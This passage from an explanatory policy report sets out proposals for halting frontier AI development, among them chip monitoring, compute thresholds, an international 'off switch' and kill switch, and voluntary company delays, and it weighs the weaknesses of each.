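To enforce the limits, governments would have to know where the chips are. Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips through sales records, electricity use, whistleblowers and inspections, while officials would track new ones from the factory. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access to check whether the chips were training models or running them. Better on-chip controls could later reduce the need for inspectors.

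An H100 can do up to 990 trillion operations a second, so 16 can do about 1.6 × 10¹⁶. At that speed, they would need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, which makes secretly training a large model on them impractical. But they would reach the post-training limit of 10²³ FLOP in 73 days, or about five months at half speed. The exemption for small groups of chips is therefore a much weaker safeguard against someone improving an existing open-weight model.

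The council in charge would initially consist of the United States and China, each with a veto. The head of a technical body could tighten the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would expire after 30 days unless the council approved it. This works like a circuit breaker with a time limit, but either country could use its veto to end an emergency measure that the other considers essential.

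The agreement also has a rough rule for restarting development, based on progress in AI alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Governments might resume development once researchers had reliably solved alignment problems for years and agreed that their methods worked. Countries that broke the rules would face diplomatic pressure, then sanctions and possibly action to disrupt their projects.

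### Weaknesses its drafters acknowledge

Scher and colleagues say the political will for such an agreement does not exist. They call their numbers guesses and accept that the agreement would cost industry money, mean giving up the US lead in AI and risk exposing secrets to inspectors.

They are also unsure whether inspectors could find a secret government project. Because the draft lets countries keep their chips, a government that abandoned the agreement might build a dangerous system before others could stop it. Destroying the chips and the factories could extend the time needed to build one to a decade or more, but would also take away the AI services the agreement is meant to preserve.

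An earlier proposal dealt with rivalry by moving the most advanced work into one international laboratory. *Taking control* (Miotti, 2025) describes this laboratory, the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), an idea that dates from 2023. Miotti leads ControlAI, which later worked on Britain's last-resort clause. Only MAGIC could train models above 10²⁴ FLOP. It would also maintain a "kill switch" with three parts: monitoring to detect danger, an alarm to alert officials, and a response that halts training or withdraws a model. Regulators would hold regular drills to measure how long a halt takes. MAGIC would continue frontier research under international control, whereas MIRI's draft would stop it everywhere.

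### How better training methods weaken the thresholds

Both proposals use a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, but reaching a given level of ability takes less computing power every year. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that the amount needed falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, 10²⁴ FLOP in late 2025 could achieve what would have taken about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP two years earlier, when Miotti first proposed the limit.

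Progress may now be faster than threefold a year. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that it had sped up sharply since about the summer. If the yearly gain were sixfold, models now over the limit would fit under it much sooner.

| Computing power the model needs today | Years until 10²⁴ FLOP is enough, at 3× a year | At 6× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 2.1 | 1.3 |
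| 10²⁶ FLOP | 4.2 | 2.6 |

Governments could keep lowering the limit, but they would have to monitor ever smaller groups of chips. At a threefold gain each year, the exemption for 16 H100s would have to shrink to about five after one year and fewer than two after two years. After three years, a single H100 would exceed the limit. Eventually the rules would have to cover home computers, and Scher and colleagues consider this morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

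They therefore also want to ban research into better training methods. They think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers. But the ban would be harder to enforce if AI systems could do this research themselves, since there would be fewer people to watch.

Average rates also hide sudden jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing power needed by a factor of about seven on its own. Developers can also improve a model's answers by letting it reason for longer when it runs, which a limit on training doesn't cover. Compute thresholds can therefore gain a few years, but they can't support a halt of several decades unless the research stops too.

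### Building the switch and deciding to use it

Governments can build the means to stop AI development without agreeing to stop it. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) call the technical, legal and institutional means of stopping AI development an "off switch" and a worldwide moratorium a "halt". They favour building the off switch now and expect a halt to follow. They consider it uncontroversial that humanity should at least be able to stop AI development.

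According to MIRI's *Summary*, governments might use the off switch after a disaster that they recognise as a warning. They might also use it earlier, since a warning may never come. The infrastructure could take years to build, so a government that waits for the disaster may have no switch to use. People who doubt that AI threatens human survival could still want the switch, because it would also help against terrorism.

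Others want AI development to stop immediately. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then to negotiate an international slowdown (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier,” Part 2*). If China insisted on racing, the group would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and argues that a driver who can't see the edge should stop, not just slow down.

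Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants to slow development but calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that a pause would delay great benefits. His objection is stronger against a US pause than against a verified agreement that also binds China. Scher and colleagues themselves estimated in 2025 that a US pause would gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. Kimi's 93-day gap suggests a US pause might now gain less, although that comparison leaves out models that American companies haven't released.

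A body that tracks every large group of chips and can stop them could also cut off a political opponent or a rival country, so the fear of concentrated power applies even if nobody ever uses the switch. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of lasting authoritarian control as medium under their preferred plan, no lower than under today's light regulation. Scher and colleagues reply that without an agreement, between one and ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. That argument will persuade only readers who think someone is likely to build one soon and be able to control it. For others, the better protection is to limit what the body may do, require several countries to approve its actions and make its decisions public.

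### Voluntary halts by companies

Companies can also halt without chip controls or an international agreement. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to set their own limits on the risks they would accept, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep it within those limits. Miotti had criticised an earlier policy of this kind because it let a company abandon its promises if it thought a competitor was creating too much risk.

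Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that on November 30, 2026, Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. But forecasters at the AI Futures Project expect the delay to postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days. Other companies can keep working in the meantime, and Anthropic can still improve its methods.

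Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop better ones. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. The delays add up because the wait applies to every new model, but each wait slows research only a little because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

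Amodei wants a law to require waits of 60 to 90 days. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) doubts that the industry can restrain itself without such a law, because its commercial interests conflict with its safety concerns. Amodei likens METR's independent monitoring of Anthropic to bank supervision, but Karpf objects that bank regulators are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. Even a legally required wait of 60 days would be much shorter than the "extra year or two" Amodei hopes to gain.
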